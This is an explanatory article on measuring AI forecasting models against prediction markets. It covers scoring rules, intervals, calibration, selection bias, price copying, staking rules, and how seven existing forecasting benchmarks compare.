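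Forecasters should also answer every question, because there is no good way to score missing answers. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score instead of their average, which gives them a reason to answer more. When it ranked professionals and bots together in spring 2026, the bot Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-best average of the 20 leading entrants, but it answered only 71 of 99 questions, so its total score placed it 15th. According to Dominus, ForecastBench instead requires a model to answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and counts each missing forecast as 0.5. On the invented questions, a missing answer would not change the copier's expected penalty when the price is 0.50, but would raise it from 0.09 to 0.25 on a favourite.

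The time matters because prices become more accurate as events approach. In this example, the ten-day delay on ForecastBench worsens a copier's score by more than a third of the informed forecaster's edge. The test should also save the bid and asking prices, so that a wide spread isn't mistaken for a disagreement.

Testers should choose questions without regard to how they turned out. In Hindcast, Ye and colleagues wanted markets that Reddit had discussed in advance, so they used an automated probe to rate how strongly earlier posts supported the side that eventually won, and kept only the markets with strong evidence. If that filter favoured markets where the posts pointed to the right answer, a model that reads the same posts would look better than it would on markets chosen without knowing the outcomes. A filter that only counted relevant posts would avoid the problem.

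For backtests, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions where every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test, which removes cases like the one about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday. They also suggest leaving a few months between a model's stated training cutoff and the first question. Starting after the model's release date is safer, but the instructions that a company adds to its chatbot can still mention later events.

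A test should also report results by subject. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of ForecastBench's questions in which 3,220 of 6,402 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict. Sports made up 468 of the 914 questions from Polymarket, and Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym that day. A good average on such a mixture is weak evidence of skill at forecasting, say, drug approvals.

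Results by price range are useful too. The informed forecaster's edge is 0.04 on questions priced at 0.50 and zero on the favourites. If only one question in ten were priced at 0.50, its average edge would fall from 0.02 to 0.004, even though its ability hadn't changed. Dominus found a similar pattern in ForecastBench, where the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is least certain. The difference between the most and least certain price ranges was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market.

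### Publish the edge with an interval

The main result should be the forecaster's edge over the market under both the Brier score and the log score, with a confidence interval for each. The tester should subtract the forecaster's penalty from the market's on each question and calculate the interval from those differences. The informed forecaster and the market give the same probabilities on the favourites, so the difference in their penalties there is zero whatever the outcome. By the standard used earlier (a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection), the tester needs about 260 questions to show that the informed forecaster beats the market. If the tester instead compared the forecaster's average on one set of questions with the market's average on another, equally difficult set, luck on the favourites wouldn't cancel out, and each set would need about 1,150 questions.

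Here are the edges and the typical 95% intervals for a test with 350 independent questions:

| Forecaster | Brier edge | Interval | Log edge | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed forecaster | +0.020 | +0.006 to +0.034 | +0.041 | +0.012 to +0.071 |
| Exaggerator | −0.011 | −0.042 to +0.019 | −0.121 | −0.221 to −0.021 |

The log result rules out that the exaggerator is better than the market, but the Brier result doesn't. Each time the exaggerator is wrong on a question priced at 0.50, its log score is 2.3 worse than the market's, and this happens often enough to make the difference detectable. Showing that the exaggerator is worse than the market would take about 390 questions with the log score and about 4,200 with the Brier score. This is a practical reason to publish both scores, whichever mistakes matter more.

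The interval also has to allow for questions that share a cause. Yang and colleagues collected 72,136 contracts for Prophet Arena, but these belonged to only 1,367 events, or about 53 contracts per event. The safe choice is to average within each event and then calculate the interval from those averages.

Testers who convert the scores to a friendlier scale should keep the original numbers as well. Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated the progress of AI models on ForecastBench with a straight line to estimate when they would match superforecasters. Using Brier scores, the answer was March 2027. After the change to the Brier Index it was May 2027, although the forecasts were the same, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. (The institute announced probable parity in July 2026, before either date.)

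A test should report the calibration curve alongside the edge, with the number of forecasts in each bin. For the exaggerator, the curve would show that events it put at 5% happened 30% of the time. The error would look smaller at the top of the curve. If the bins are 0.1 wide, the forecasts of 0.90 and 0.95 share a bin, where the average forecast is 92% and the events happened 83% of the time. This hides that the forecasts of 0.90 were perfectly calibrated and those of 0.95 were off by 25 points. Grouping the forecasts by market price as well would separate them.

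If the curve shows a consistent bias, the tester can fit a correction to earlier questions and report the corrected edge on later ones. For the exaggerator, the corrected edge would be close to +0.020. The report should also include the uncorrected edge, since it measures the forecasts that users receive.

### Test with and without the price

On the invented questions, a forecaster that knew only the base rate, 0.70, would score 0.21, and one that copied the price would score 0.17. Any model that can read a price can therefore improve its score by 0.04 just by copying it, which is twice the informed forecaster's edge over the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite early ForecastBench results in which leading models scored about 0.122 on market questions when they saw the crowd's forecasts and 0.136 when they didn't. The general public scored 0.121, so the models looked about as accurate as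 the public only when they could see the crowd's forecasts, and clearly less accurate otherwise.

Paleka and colleagues think that ambitious tests should measure a model's edge over the crowd, and that testers can then show the model past prices openly. They point out that human forecasters also see the crowd's view but have an incentive to improve on it. This approach is sensible for subjects with a liquid market. It also avoids the problem that a model may find the crowd's opinion even when testers don't provide it. On Manifold, for example, people started betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and explained their reasoning.

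But many of the questions that people want answered have no market. A company that asks whether its main supplier will miss a deadline can't give the model a price to start from, and a model that is good at adjusting market prices may be poor at forecasting without them. Testers should run the same model on the same questions with and without market prices, blocking prediction-market sites in the run without them. According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to retire ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard, which covers models that don't get prices. Unless the institute publishes those results elsewhere, it will be harder to see how well models forecast without prices.

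For the run in which models see the price, a test should also report the score of a forecaster that just copies the price, so that readers can see which models add anything to the price. Dominus suggests drawing this score as a line across ForecastBench's leaderboard, which would take the institute almost no work because its code already calculates what is needed.

### When profit is the right measure

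Profit is the right measure when the product is a trader. A customer who gives an AI agent $1,000 cares about what is left after fees, and a fund may be happy to employ the exaggerator, provided someone else decides how much it bets. Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading as a test of a finished forecasting system, with separate results for each subject and time horizon. They would report profits only after the system has beaten others on the Brier score, the log score and calibration. That order makes sense for testing a forecaster, but it would reject the exaggerator as a trader even though its bets make money.

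The profit depends on the staking rule, however. These are the results for the invented questions priced at 0.50, under three rules:

| Staking rule | Informed forecaster | Exaggerator |
|---|---|---|
| One contract per question | gains 20 cents on average | gains 20 cents on average |
| Contracts in proportion to p − q | gains 4 cents on average | gains 9 cents on average |
| Full Kelly bets, starting with $100, after seven wins in ten | has $228 | has $9 |

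Under the second rule, the exaggerator earns more than twice as much as the informed forecaster because it buys more than twice as many contracts. Under the third, it bets 90% of its money each time, so three losses nearly wipe it out. A developer who picked the rule after seeing the results could make the exaggerator look better than the informed forecaster, equal to it or much worse. The tester should announce one rule before the test and use it for every model. If the trading system chooses its own stakes, the tester can run it live and then send the copier's or a random forecaster's probabilities through the same trading program to see how much of the profit depends on the forecasts.

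A betting rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one. PolyBench, a test of seven models on 38,666 yes-or-no Polymarket contracts, discards every prediction with a stated confidence below 0.6 and every bet without a positive expected profit. It then stakes more when the model is more confident. Suppose a model correctly gives one contract a probability of 0.95 when the price is $0.94, and another a probability of 0.70 when the price is $0.50. The test would stake more on the first, even though the first returns about 1% on average and the second returns 40%. If "confidence" means the probability of the chosen side, the test also discards profitable bets such as buying a contract for $0.10 when it has a 15% chance.

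PolyBench also reports an annualised yield, which adjusts returns for how long the money is invested. This is useful to an investor, but it magnifies luck on short contracts, since a 1% gain in one day becomes 365% a year even without compounding. PolyBench's third measure, the Sharpe ratio, divides the average return by how much the returns vary. This penalises erratic results, but it doesn't separate skill in forecasting from skill in choosing how much to bet.

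A trading test should report the account's final balance and its largest fall from a peak, because a customer may not be able to wait out a loss of half the account. It should publish win rates only next to the average price paid, count contracts instead of bets, and list early sales separately. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that the win rate in Prediction Arena ignores the size of positions and their risk.

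### What current tests report

The table covers seven tests mentioned so far. "Reference" is whatever a reader can compare the AI's result with.

| Test | What the AI produces | Main measures | Reference | Does the AI get market prices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Probabilities | Brier Index, adjusted for difficulty | Superforecasters in 2024; the market price on the due date | Usually, on the main leaderboard |
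| Metaculus FutureEval | Probabilities, including ranges for numbers | Differences in log scores | Other bots; professionals | No professional forecasts; other sources vary by bot |
| Prophet Arena | Probabilities | Brier score, calibration error, return on simulated bets | Market price | Yes |
| Foresight Arena | Probabilities | Brier score, edge over the market | Market price at the deadline | Yes |
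| Prediction Arena | Trades | Account value, profit, return, win rate, largest fall | Other models; the starting balance | Yes |
| Hindcast | Probabilities | Accuracy, Brier score | Market price at the same past moment | No |
| PolyBench | Predictions with a stated confidence | Confidence-weighted return, annualised yield, Sharpe ratio | Breaking even | Yes |

None of the seven has both the Brier score and the log score among its main measures. Yang and colleagues criticize most earlier work for relying on a single measure, and Prophet Arena does the most to correct this. But all its models see the market price, so its results can't show how well they would forecast without it. Foresight Arena measures the edge over the market, and its public records would let anyone add log scores. It accepts any probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.0001, and a forecast of exactly 0 can make the log score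 infinite, so they would first have to limit the forecasts to a narrower range.

Of the seven, only Metaculus is built mainly on the log score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the raw score is always negative on yes-or-no questions, which people found unintuitive, so the platform uses versions that can be positive. In its ranking of AI models, it converts the differences between models into a skill score and sets GPT-4o at zero. A positive score therefore means that a model forecasts better than GPT-4o, an old model, not that it beats a crowd or a market. The matches between bots and professionals are much more informative, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

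Hindcast records the market price at the right moment but makes limited use of it. On the invented questions, accuracy is 80% for both the informed forecaster and the exaggerator, and 70% for both the copier and the favourite buyer. Ye and colleagues also measure how far each forecast was from the market price. By that measure the copier would be perfect, and the informed forecaster, 0.10 away on average, would look worse than the favourite buyer, at 0.045. Subtracting the model's Brier penalty from the market's on each question would use the same data and show which forecasters knew more than the market.

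Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call Foresight Arena and Prediction Arena complementary, since one measures forecasting and the other trading. A single test could measure both. In Prediction Arena, a model submits orders to buy or sell, with an optional explanation. Zhang and colleagues could also require a probability for each Kalshi contract on their list, including those the model doesn't trade. The models' profits and losses could stay the same, and readers could check whether the models that lost least also forecast best.
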